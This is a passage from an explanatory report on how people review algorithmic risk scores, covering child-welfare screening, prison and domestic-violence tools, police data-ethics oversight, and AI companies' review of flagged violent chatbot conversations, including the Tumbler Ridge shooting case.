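| Injury admissions per child | 0.17 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent or emergency admissions per child | 0.54 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol per child | 0.08 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Children among the most harmed 1% | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05, and the p-value for the fall in injuries is slightly higher. The data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. The researchers had not planned to test the most impressive result, the fall in the number of badly harmed children. The score probably did protect some children, but the estimate of 21%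 is too imprecise to rely on as an exact figure.

#### How the teams used the score

When the teams could see the scores, they investigated about as many children as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. But they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the teams had no score. Among children who scored 20 and whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score, and only 0.1 when they could.

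A score can improve decisions even though it doesn't make high-scoring children more likely to get a visit. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from piecing together a long family history, so they could think about what had changed. When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all of the benefit was in harder cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the team talked for at least 15 minutes. These patterns fit that explanation, but notes are an imperfect record of what people were thinking.

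#### Would the tool have done better alone?

State law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score, so the researchers could not use scores alone to decide any real cases. Instead, they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Nobody knows how the children whom the teams investigated would have fared without a visit. For those with scores below the top 30%, the researchers made the assumption most favorable to the tool, that these children would have been no worse off.

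Even so, the teams with the score did slightly better, unless an investigation does far more good than seems realistic. The difference was well within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the tool together would do better than the tool alone. On children's health, it would be safer to say that the teams did about as well as a generous estimate of what the tool could have done.

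The case for teams is stronger on fairness. The tool alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did, with no sign that this would have protected their children better. The score also seems to have corrected a bias in the teams. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children over 40 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children, and with it the gap almost disappeared. But only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

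The gaps in later harm between disadvantaged children and others also narrowed by at least half, but this could be chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported this result as highly significant because of an error in the statistical software's calculation.

#### What the trial says about teams

Larger teams reduced some of these gaps in harm more than smaller teams did, but they did not clearly reduce overall harm more. Team size was not randomly assigned, so the days with larger teams may have differed in other ways.

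Teams made every decision in the trial, with or without the score, and all their members came from one profession. The results therefore show what a score adds to such a team, but not whether a team does better than a lone social worker. The trial is still encouraging about automation bias, since these teams used a score for over a year without simply following it. This may be because they worked in a group, or because they always had the new report and knew that the tool did not use it.

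### Teams that mix professions

*Structured professional judgment of violence risk in forensic clinical practice* (de Vogel and de Ruiter, 2006) tests mixed teams more directly, with 127 male patients at a Dutch forensic psychiatric hospital. For each patient, a researcher, a treatment supervisor and a group leader made separate ratings on the HCR-20, a structured list of 20 risk factors, then discussed them and agreed on a joint rating. The joint ratings predicted physical violence during treatment better than those of any single group. The group leaders' own ratings were the least accurate.

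This favors case conferences, but there are two possible explanations. The raters may have learned something from one another, or their individual errors may have partly cancelled out, as they would if a clerk had averaged the three ratings. Grove and Meehl would want to see the joint rating do better than that average before anyone paid for the meeting.

Differences in reviewers' training may matter less than differences in the information they have. When 21 clinicians from several professions in Ontario rated the same three patients on the HCR-20, they agreed closely, though least about the factors for managing future risk. If a psychologist and a social worker give nearly the same ratings, asking both adds little unless one of them has new information. Close agreement also doesn't show that the raters are right. Many professionals once agreed that arsonists like Thomas were very likely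 to reoffend.

#### Catalonia's prisons

RisCanvi is a rare example of software whose results are routinely reviewed by a team from different professions. Professionals interview the prisoner, read his record and fill in 43 items about his criminal history, family, health and attitudes. An algorithm turns these into risk levels for four outcomes, including violent reoffending and self-harm. A team, which may include some of the interviewers, then decides how to interpret the result. Staff usually repeat the process every six months.

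Accounts differ on how often the teams change the algorithm's result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the teams' evaluations seem to match the result in the great majority of cases. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, writes that the team usually modifies or refines it. Both could be true if most changes are small.

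In discussion groups held by Portela and colleagues, some people who use RisCanvi at work said that they "compensate" for a high rating on one item with a lower rating on another, so that the final score matches what they think the prisoner deserves. If this is common, a high rate of agreement with the algorithm may show that the professionals' own judgments shaped the score. The team's second opinion would then be partly its own earlier judgment, which looks objective because it has gone through a formula.

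The same professionals said that some colleagues view prisoners more punitively and others more protectively, and that this affects how they fill in the items. They wanted experienced evaluators to check one another's ratings. This is a sensible reason to have a team, since a colleague who also knows the prisoner is well placed to ask why an item has changed.

The researchers also tested how much a score helps people who work alone, using an improved version of the algorithm and 11 cases. Among 68 participants with relevant training, some in criminology or prison work and others in data science, the average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71 after they saw the score. The algorithm alone had an AUC of 0.75 on these cases, so the participants would have done better still by copying it. With so few cases, the exact figures mean little. Castillo Ocaranza, one of the researchers, sums up their work by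 saying that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient.

Teams also take up a lot of staff time, and a team cannot catch anything in a case it has not assessed. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports on 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents, including self-harm, in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. At the time of the incident, 79% had no valid RisCanvi assessment, either because staff had not done one yet or because it was more than six months old. For these prisoners, a quick review by one person might have been more useful than a thorough review that had not happened.

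### How groups go wrong

A team whose members know different things can still fail to use what they know. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose among candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, the groups usually chose the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided up that candidate's good points so that each member knew only some of them. These groups usually chose another candidate, even though they had all the facts between them. They spent most of the discussion on what everyone already knew.

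Martin's case could easily go the same way. Everyone on the team has read about his nine quiet years at the warehouse, so they are likely to discuss those. The police officer may then decide that a legal shotgun is not worth mentioning, and the social worker may decide the same about the eviction. The team would close the case without discussing either fact, even though its members had all the evidence between them.

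Members may also defer to rank. Once the senior psychiatrist has said that a man is harmless, a junior social worker who visits him every week may keep her doubts to herself. In the Dutch hospital, each rater had to commit to a rating before the discussion, which makes it harder to simply defer. But deference can be reasonable when some raters are more accurate than others. The hospital's group leaders were the least accurate, so a team there would have had some reason to give more weight to the other raters' views.

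Discussion can also make a group's view more extreme, because members who already lean one way hear more arguments for that side. A team that is slightly worried about Martin may decide to send armed police, and one that is slightly reassured may stop watching him.

#### When the software breaks the tie

When a group uses software, its members can defer to the software as well as to each other. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked members of the public to predict whether real defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction made by COMPAS, the commercial tool in the Loomis case. Of the participants, 93 worked alone, and the others formed 92 groups of two or three that discussed each case in an online chat until they agreed.

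| | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The groups were not significantly more accurate than the individuals. They followed COMPAS more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and since it was right in only 57% of these cases, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If COMPAS had been right 90% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, the groups would have been right in about 72% of cases and the individuals in about 61%.

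The chat logs suggest that groups deferred more partly because some used COMPAS to settle arguments. One member wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". Groups seemed more willing to reject the prediction when a member had a definite reason, such as that the defendant's only earlier offence was committed as a juvenile. Groups that rightly overruled COMPAS were also more confident than people who did so alone.

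The groups did better on one measure of fairness. People working alone were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was about 2 points.

Chiang and colleagues also looked at whether groups did better when their members thought differently. They compared 13 groups whose members had judged earlier cases in very different ways with 79 groups whose members were more alike. The diverse groups followed COMPAS less often (60% of the time against 75%) but were no more accurate. Thirteen groups are too few to settle the question, and the members differed only in their opinions. Everyone had the same eight facts about each defendant, so nobody could add information the others lacked, such as that a defendant had a shotgun or had been evicted.

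These were anonymous strangers without training, and a team of professionals who work together every week may behave differently. The Colorado social workers did not simply follow the score. Still, using the software to break ties would be a particularly bad habit in threat assessment. Every case reaches the team because the software flagged it or somebody reported it, so a team that settles disagreements by following the flag will always judge the case dangerous, even though most flags are false.

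## What victim and community advocates add

Victim advocates support people who have been hurt or threatened, and they can tell a review team things about a case that its professionals don't know. Community advocates more often argue about the software, including whether the police should use it at all. Researchers have measured how well victims predict further violence, and those predictions may be the most useful information an advocate can pass on. The evidence on community advocates comes mostly from interviews, official reviews and the public record of a few disputes.

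### How well victims predict further violence

Galina Komar told an American judge that her former boyfriend, who had assaulted her and was stalking her, would kill her. The judge released him because he faced no new charges. The former boyfriend then tracked her down at the car dealership where she worked and shot her and himself. The judge later said that nothing distinguished the case from hundreds of other minor assault cases that did not end in murder. The case file may have contained nothing unusual, but the judge also had to decide how much weight to give Komar's prediction.

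Weisz, Tolman and Saunders asked 177 women who had suffered severe domestic violence what they expected to happen, then interviewed them again four months later. According to the University of Michigan's *Battered women are good predictors of future abuse*, nearly all the women who had predicted no further violence were right, as were most of those who had strongly predicted more. The women's predictions also significantly improved on a forecast from established risk factors.

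Heckert and Gondolf (2004) used a longer follow-up in *Predicting Levels of Abuse and Reassault Among Batterer Program Participants*, with data on 840 men at four programmes for domestic abusers. Researchers interviewed the men and their partners every three months for 15 months, and 70% of the women took part. The women's sense of their own risk was an important predictor of repeated assault. In a related article, *Battered women's perceptions of risk versus risk factors and instruments*, Gondolf and Heckert (2004) found that adding women's perceptions significantly improved the prediction of repeated assault.

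The women based their predictions partly on facts that a form can record, such as earlier abuse, the man's drinking and his access to them. *Determinants of Women's Perceptions of Risk in Battering Relationships* (Gondolf and Heckert, 2003) suggests that women may also use subtler cues and experience that they cannot easily put into words. If so, a tool could include a question about the woman's own prediction, but a longer list of facts could not replace her judgement.

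#### Victims against four tools

The most detailed comparison is *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study* (Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2005). The researchers interviewed 1,307 women in New York and Los Angeles, recruited mainly through family courts, emergency calls and shelters. Each woman rated from 1 to 10 how likely her partner or former partner was to assault her in the next year, and how likely he was to hurt her seriously. She also answered the questions from two risk tools, picked at random from four. The researchers reached 782 of the women again six to twelve months later. The table gives AUCs based on what these women reported.

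| | Any further assault | Severe assault |
|---|---|---|
| Danger Assessment | 0.635 | 0.670 |
| Women's own ratings | 0.599 | 0.610 |
| DVSI | 0.508 | 0.597 |
| DV-MOSAIC | 0.513 | 0.589 |
| K-SID | 0.516 | 0.514 |

The Danger Assessment, a list of 20 yes-or-no questions that advocates usually ask, predicted slightly better than the women themselves did. Only about half the women answered each tool's questions, so a gap this small could be due to chance. The other three tools were hardly better than a random guess at predicting whether there would be any further assault.

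The comparison may be unfair to those three. Probation or court officers normally complete the DVSI and the K-SID using criminal records or interviews with the man, and DV-MOSAIC was not designed as a questionnaire. Many women also protected themselves after the first interview, which can make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. Of those who rated their risk as high, 36% went into hiding, compared with 24% of those who rated it as low. When Roehl and colleagues adjusted for such precautions, all four tools predicted severe assault about as well as the women did, or better.

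An AUC of about 0.6 is modest, and a woman's belief that she is safe gives only limited reassurance. Men assaulted 39% of the women who had rated their risk high and 23% of those who had rated it low. *Assessing Risk Factors for Intimate Partner Homicide* reports that almost half of the murdered women studied had not recognised how much danger they were in.

*Intimate Partner Violence Victims' Accuracy in Assessing Their Risk of Re-abuse* (Bennett Cattaneo, Bell and colleagues, 2007) reports that 66% of 246 women followed for 18 months correctly predicted whether they would be abused again. Predicting no abuse for everyone would have been right 74% of the time, but the women's predictions were still informative. The published percentages imply that about 37% of those who expected abuse suffered it, compared with about 21% of those who did not expect it.

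The kind of mistake a woman made depended partly on her circumstances. When women with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were wrong, they tended to overestimate the danger. Women who drank more or used drugs were more likely to underestimate it. Women whose partners had stalked them more were especially likely to correctly predict further abuse. How long a woman had known the man made no clear difference.

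#### What an advocate adds to the score

Holdford, Moore and Connor-Smith (2011) summarise the research as showing that a risk tool and a victim's assessment predict better together than either does alone. This supports asking victims for their assessment, but some tools already include it. VioGén, for example, has a question about whether the woman thinks the man could seriously hurt or kill her. An officer who raises the risk level only because the woman is afraid may be counting her fear twice, much as probation officers double-counted drug problems.

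An advocate can add more by finding out why a woman is afraid. Suppose a woman tells an officer that her former husband will kill her, and the officer ticks the box for that on the form. A week later, she tells an advocate that he has learned her new address and started giving away his possessions. The form may not include either fact, but the police can check both. An advocate may also hear about violence that the woman was too shocked or ashamed to describe at the police station.

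The women in these studies knew the men well and had already suffered violence from them, so the results may not apply to other threats. For example, a manager who receives an angry email from a former employee may know little about that person's life. The former employee's sister or a close friend might be better able to judge the risk, but these studies did not test how well relatives or friends predict violence.

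### Advocates on high-risk teams

Some American communities give advocates a formal place on a domestic violence high-risk team. The Jeanne Geiger Crisis Center's *Domestic Violence High Risk Team Model Overview* (2019) describes the best-known version, which the centre developed in Massachusetts. An independent domestic violence agency leads or co-leads the team and employs its coordinator. The other core members come from the police, the prosecutor's office, probation, parole and prisons. Hospital staff and people who run programmes for abusers may also join.

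A case goes through the team roughly as follows:

1. An advocate completes the Danger Assessment with the woman, or a police officer completes a shorter version at the scene.
2. If the result is high, the advocate or officer considers referring the case to the team.
3. The advocate asks the woman to sign a release. Without it, she does not share what the woman has told her.
4. The team decides whether to accept the case, and its members pool what they know. They meet at least monthly and have a faster procedure for emergencies.
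5. They agree on a plan, which may affect the charges, bail and conditions of release.
6. Each agency reports back on what it has done, and the team changes the plan if the danger changes.

The advocate supplies facts and helps keep the plan workable for the woman. For instance, a prosecutor may think the woman should move to a shelter, but she may be unwilling to leave her job or take her children out of school. The centre designed the model partly for women who cannot or will not go to a shelter. The centre argues that an advocate should lead because the advocate's agency is the only one whose main purpose is to serve the victim.

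The centre's best-known evidence is its local record. It told Northshore Magazine that the Newburyport area had eight homicides in the ten years before the team started in 2005 and none in the 17 years after. At the earlier rate there would have been about 14 in those 17 years, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But the centre started the team after an unusually bad period, so the rate might have fallen anyway, and the comparison includes no similar towns without a team.

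The US Justice Department funded a larger study, *Evaluation of the Domestic Violence Homicide Prevention Initiative*, by Kaufman, Maxwell and Sullivan (2025). Only one of the four communities in the programme set up a high-risk team, while the others used a different model, so the study could not show how well such teams work in general. Its main outcome was further incidents in police records. This measure could make a helpful team look harmful, because a woman who trusts her advocate may call the police more often. Official records also miss many assaults. In the study by Roehl and colleagues, criminal justice records captured only 18% of the further assaults that women reported.

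None of these studies separates the advocate's contribution from the rest of the team's work. To measure it, researchers could have teams rate each case before and after hearing from the advocate, then check which rating better predicted the outcome. The research does show that victims have useful information, but the claim that advocates improve a team's decisions is based on the experience of people who run the teams.

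### The outside audit of VioGén

Advocates can also examine the tool used in every case. The Eticas Foundation tried to do this with VioGén. Its staff contacted Spain's Interior Ministry in 2018 but got a meeting only after they asked a member of Congress for help. The ministry never accepted their offer of a free, confidential audit. In 2021, Eticas began an audit without the ministry's data, working with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of more than 27,000 women who have survived domestic violence.

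Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) draws on interviews with 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, an online survey answered by seven lawyers, and interviews with two representatives of Ana Bella. It also draws on published research on the tool and court records of women killed by their partners or former partners.

#### What the women said

More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had gone to the police straight after an attack and found it hard to remember events in order. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another thought the score set the distance in a restraining order. A migrant woman said officers in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Officers in another city accepted it, and VioGén rated her risk as high.

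Her account reveals an error that a study of scores would miss, because the first officers never entered her case. The court records point to a larger gap, since 73% of the women killed between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén had never reported their killer to the police. No reviewer of VioGén's ratings could have helped these women, but an organisation trusted by abused women might have reached some of them.

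Eticas has published two conflicting versions of the audit's often-cited finding on how many women knew their score. The full report and its Spanish version, *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), say that 35% of the women, or about 11 of the 31, had not been told their score. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary on Eticas' website, says that only 35% had been told. The summary probably reversed the figure. Even by the full report's figure, about a third of the women could not have challenged a low rating, because they did not know their score.

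These statements come from a small group of women, who Eticas says do not represent all women who use the system. The auditors found them through a survivors' network, which may attract people with particular experiences or views. The interviews can show that a problem exists, such as officers failing to explain the score, but not how common it is across Spain.

#### What the auditors could infer without the data

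Eticas describes its method as reverse engineering, which means working out how a system behaves from its inputs and outputs. This was difficult because the auditors had no VioGén ratings for individual women. They knew only whether each murdered woman had reported the man and whether she had received protection.

Of 126 women who had reported an abuser, 55 had received protection and 71 had not. Eticas, which audited VioGén, treated the 71 as cases that the software had rated too low. But it acknowledges that the records also reflect judges' decisions. A judge might have refused a protection order despite a high rating, which would be the judge's error rather than the software's.

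The same problem affects the audit's claim that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children. Among the murdered women, 48 of 100 with children had received protection, compared with 6 of 21 without. If having children made no difference, a gap of this size would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The share who had received protection was almost the same whether or not a woman's children were under age (44% against 45%). The records are a reason to check the real scores for bias, but they do not show that the scores were biased.

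The auditors also used documents to confirm that officers can raise VioGén's risk level but never lower it. They found that its developers had set the thresholds partly to match the resources available for protection. A woman's level therefore depends on how many women the police have the resources to protect, as well as on the danger she faces. An officer reviewing her case cannot correct that, because it is a decision about public spending. Community groups want a say in such decisions.

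Eticas asked for officers to justify every rating, for earlier legal and psychological help, and for regular consultation with women's organisations. It also criticised VioGén for placing about 45% of cases at the lowest level, whose name suggested no risk. VioGén 2 later dropped that label. Others had also criticised the tool by then, so it is hard to say how much the Eticas audit contributed to this change.

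### A standing committee in the West Midlands

Outside audits usually come after a tool is in use. West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has a data ethics committee that can comment earlier. The force and the elected police and crime commissioner set it up together in 2019. Its part-time members come from outside the force and have a range of backgrounds, including law, technology and community work. They read proposals from the force's data scientists and can question the scientists directly.

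The committee can advise the force to go ahead with a project, change it or stop it. The chief constable makes the final decision and may reject the advice. The commissioner's office publishes papers and minutes, so outsiders can often see what the members objected to.

The committee's clearest effect on a violence tool came in 2020. Developers were building software to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years, and they discovered a coding error that had made it look much more accurate than it was. They reported the error to the committee, whose members unanimously rejected the proposal to continue with the software in that form.

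The case shows why a project needs an outsider who can recommend stopping. People who have spent years on a tool may prefer to repair it and carry on, and public minutes make it harder to do that quietly. The case does not show that committee members are good at spotting technical faults, because the developers found the error themselves.

Marion Oswald, the legal scholar who has chaired the committee, has also co-written published assessments of it. They describe closely how the committee works, but they are not independent, and they cannot show how many bad projects the force would have abandoned without the committee.

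### The campaign against LASER

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition wanted to end the Los Angeles police programme LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) rather than advise on it. The police started LASER in 2011, and one part of it ranked people whom officers considered likely to commit violence. A person received five points each for factors such as gang membership, a handgun arrest or being on parole, and one point for each recent contact with the police. Officers then looked for the people with the most points.

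Under this method, if officers stopped a man because he had a high score, the stop could add another point and give them more reason to stop him again.

The coalition sued for records, published its own research and brought residents to public meetings. The police suspended the ranking of individuals in 2018, and the inspector general of the city's Police Commission reviewed the programme. In March 2019 he reported that officers had used inconsistent criteria to choose people. About 44% of those on the list had one or no arrests for violent crime. The police ended LASER the following month.

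Unlike Eticas, the inspector general had access to the police's own records. The campaign may have led him to examine them sooner, and his access allowed the coalition to show more clearly who was on the list. His figures support the complaint that officers chose people badly, but they do not show whether ending the programme made anybody safer. That would require comparing violence with and without it.

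### Objections and replies

Confidentiality is the most immediate worry on a high-risk team. If an advocate shares a woman's new address and it ends up in a court file, the man may find her. The crisis centre relies on signed releases and on its independence, since an independent agency is not subject to public disclosure laws. In Washington, the organisation DC SAFE similarly lets high-risk survivors decide whether an advocate may alert other agencies. A frightened woman may still feel that she has to sign to get help. If she refuses, the team loses her information, but if an advocate shared it anyway, women would soon stop confiding in the advocate.

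Critics also ask whom the advocates represent. Eticas worked with victims and complained that VioGén rated too few women as in danger. Its interviews included no men whom the police had assessed. The Los Angeles coalition spoke for people whom the police were watching, and complained that LASER singled out too many people. Both could be right about their own tool, but a single "community representative" could hardly represent both groups. An organisation can reduce the problem by separately consulting victims and the people it scores, and by publishing their disagreements.

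Advice is also easy to ignore, as the Spanish ministry showed when it declined a free audit. A committee with a veto would be harder to ignore, but it would let unelected volunteers overrule a police chief who has to answer for public safety. Publishing the committee's advice is a compromise, because the chief can still reject it but journalists and elected officials can ask why.

Some campaigners object more fundamentally that serving on an ethics committee helps the police. A force can say that a committee examined its software, just as an agency can point to a human reviewer, and both statements may reassure people more than they should. Members can reply that they stop or improve some tools the force would otherwise have used, and the unanimous vote in the West Midlands supports them. But a committee that considers projects one at a time may never discuss whether the police should be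 predicting who will become violent, and people who object to that have reason to campaign from outside.

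## Review of flagged conversations at AI companies and in schools

An AI company's reviewers usually know less about the person they are assessing than a police officer or social worker would. They can read what he typed, sometimes over many months, but can't interview him, talk to his sister or look up whether he owns a gun. They also work for the company whose product he was using. School staff usually know the pupil, but monitoring software sends them many false alarms.

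### How OpenAI reviews a conversation

OpenAI described its procedure in April 2026, two months after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge. A case can go through six steps:

1. Software scans conversations for signs of violence and other breaches of the company's rules. It uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files.
2. A trained member of staff reads the flagged messages, the conversation around them and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. She can dismiss the case, act on it or send it on for closer review.
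3. If the user has broken a rule that calls for a ban, OpenAI closes the account and may close the user's other accounts. The user can appeal.
4. Cases that suggest serious harm in the real world get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk using structured criteria.
5. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
6. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

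This design is sensible in principle because most flags need only one fairly quick review, which leaves more time for the few that may be serious. The structured criteria sound like structured professional judgement, though OpenAI's description does not list them.

The experts only advise, and OpenAI's description also leaves out who makes the final decision on calling the police, whether that person can overrule the investigators, and any time limit.

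The procedure is better at correcting false positives than false negatives. A user whom OpenAI bans by mistake can appeal and get a second review, but nobody appeals when a reviewer dismisses a flag on a dangerous user. That mistake stays hidden unless the user attacks someone or OpenAI rechecks dismissed flags, which it does not mention in its description of the procedure.

The procedure was simpler eight months earlier, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a small team trained on the company's usage policies read the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and the company said it "may" refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. The document does not mention structured criteria or experts who helped with individual cases.

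At that time, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But some attackers also intend to die, and a reviewer who saw such a person only as suicidal would not have considered telling the police.

### How much can a small team read?

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that must review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. One reviewer, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

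OpenAI's descriptions of its procedure do not include the number of reviewers or flags. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot every day and the software flags one in 100,000 of them, which makes 5,000 flags a day. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the company would need about 120 people reading for seven hours a day. A team of 20 working the same hours would have less than two minutes per flag.

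A review team that cannot keep up can read faster, let cases wait, or raise the software's threshold so that it flags fewer people. Raising the threshold is the hardest to notice from outside, because reviewers never see the people the software no longer flags. The developers of VioGén, the Spanish domestic violence tool, set its thresholds partly to match the protection that the police could provide. An AI company may be under similar pressure to limit its flags to the number its reviewers can handle.

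### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged her account, and staff reviewed it. The company banned her but did not tell the police, and she opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, she killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant and injured 27 other people before killing herself.

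OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the shooting. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI found the shooter's second account only after her name became public. The company's software for catching banned users who return had missed her.

#### What the reviewers recommended

After the shooting, OpenAI said it refers users to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (AJC, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect*, 2026). O'Leary wrote that in June 2025 "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met this threshold. "We" could mean the reviewers, their managers or both.

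The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed whether to alert the police. Other outlets' summaries of its report differ on who made the decision. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) attributes it to the group of employees, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* and Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026) attribute it to company leaders.

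Families suing OpenAI allege that the company's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that a later complaint alleges the company rejected the recommendation twice.

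OpenAI disputes this. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, took part in the original decision. In a December 2026 court filing, the company also denied that it had been protecting its reputation or valuation. No court has ruled on the dispute.

Press reports make it fairly clear that employees took the case seriously enough to debate calling the police, and that someone senior probably made the decision. The claim that the investigators formally recommended a referral comes from the lawsuits. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because the complaints describe a *credible* threat, while OpenAI denies having found *credible and imminent* planning. The investigators could have believed that Van Rootselaar was dangerous while someone else decided that she was not about to act.

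#### Where the procedure failed

The software flagged Van Rootselaar about eight months before the attack, and the staff who read her messages considered them serious enough to ban her. The failure came later, either in the rule for telling the police or in someone's decision when applying it. If the reviewers recommended a referral and their superiors refused, better training for reviewers would not have helped. If the reviewers thought the case did not meet the threshold for referral, the threshold was probably the problem.

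Requiring a threat to be imminent makes sense for an emergency call but not for threat assessment. Attackers often plan for a long time, so a warning may come months before the attack. The police can also more easily find evidence that an attack is close, such as a gun in the house or a recent threat to a neighbour. The rule therefore required OpenAI's staff to be confident about things that only the police could check.

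There is a good reason for a high threshold, though. Many people write violent fiction, make jokes in bad taste or describe angry fantasies they will never act on, and a low threshold could send police to many of their homes.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider the risk imminent. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

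That may be true, but it is easy to conclude after the attack. A fairer test would give reviewers Van Rootselaar's conversations mixed with those of other banned users, without telling them which user had killed people. It would also show how many harmless users reviewers would refer to the police under the new criteria, which O'Leary did not estimate.

The criteria had begun to change "several months" before O'Leary's letter. A company that relaxes its criteria can review the accounts it banned but did not refer under the old ones, though the letter does not mention doing this. Such a review would probably take much less work than reading new flags, since the software and the first reviewers have already picked out the worrying cases.

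A threat assessment team normally keeps watching someone it is worried about, as the team in Martin's case did by agreeing to meet again on Monday. OpenAI's ban instead meant that it could no longer follow Van Rootselaar through the first account, and it did not know about the second. In its December court filing, the company said in its defence that ChatGPT had declined more than 1,800 prompts and had urged professional help in more than 500 messages. But 1,800 refusals also seem a good reason for a person to look at an account, even if many of them had nothing to do with planning an attack.

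Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police might have visited her, found nothing they could act on and left. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town's residents that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities.

### What other companies have published

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported two users to the police within about six weeks in 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both cases.

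On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned him. He told a local news site that he had been joking, and as of early September he had faced no charges.

In the other case, a woman in Florida told Claude early one Saturday that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to accounts of her arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages and a review team read them before the company contacted the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

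Both referrals may have been right. A company that reads that someone has a gun and a named target has good reason to call the police, even if he later says he was joking. But Brinsa points out that Anthropic's policies explain only what the company *may* do, not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold. In the San Francisco case, an outsider can't tell whether the software flagged the message late, the message waited in a queue over the weekend, or staff spent that time deciding.

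The target in that case was the reviewers' own employer. Reviewers may well take a threat against their colleagues more seriously than one against strangers in another country, so a company's record on threats to its own staff may not show how it handles threats to other people.

OpenAI has published more than this, including the order of its steps and the wording of its threshold. Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram mention working with the police when there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. They don't require the harm to be imminent. Like Anthropic's policies, they describe when the company may act but not how its staff decide.

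### What the 200 referrals show

OpenAI's announcement that it made more than 200 referrals from July to September 2026 is also hard to interpret. Rijo notes that the company did not reveal which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also did not say how many flags there were or how many were dismissed. The total may have risen because more users were dangerous, because the software flagged more of them, or because the new criteria allowed more referrals.

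One of the two news reports that OpenAI linked to is about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. He had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about this and about attacks on police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy.

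If those dates are right, his detention began around 20 June. OpenAI must have made the referral before July, so the case is not one of the 200 it was supposed to illustrate. The other report concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida.

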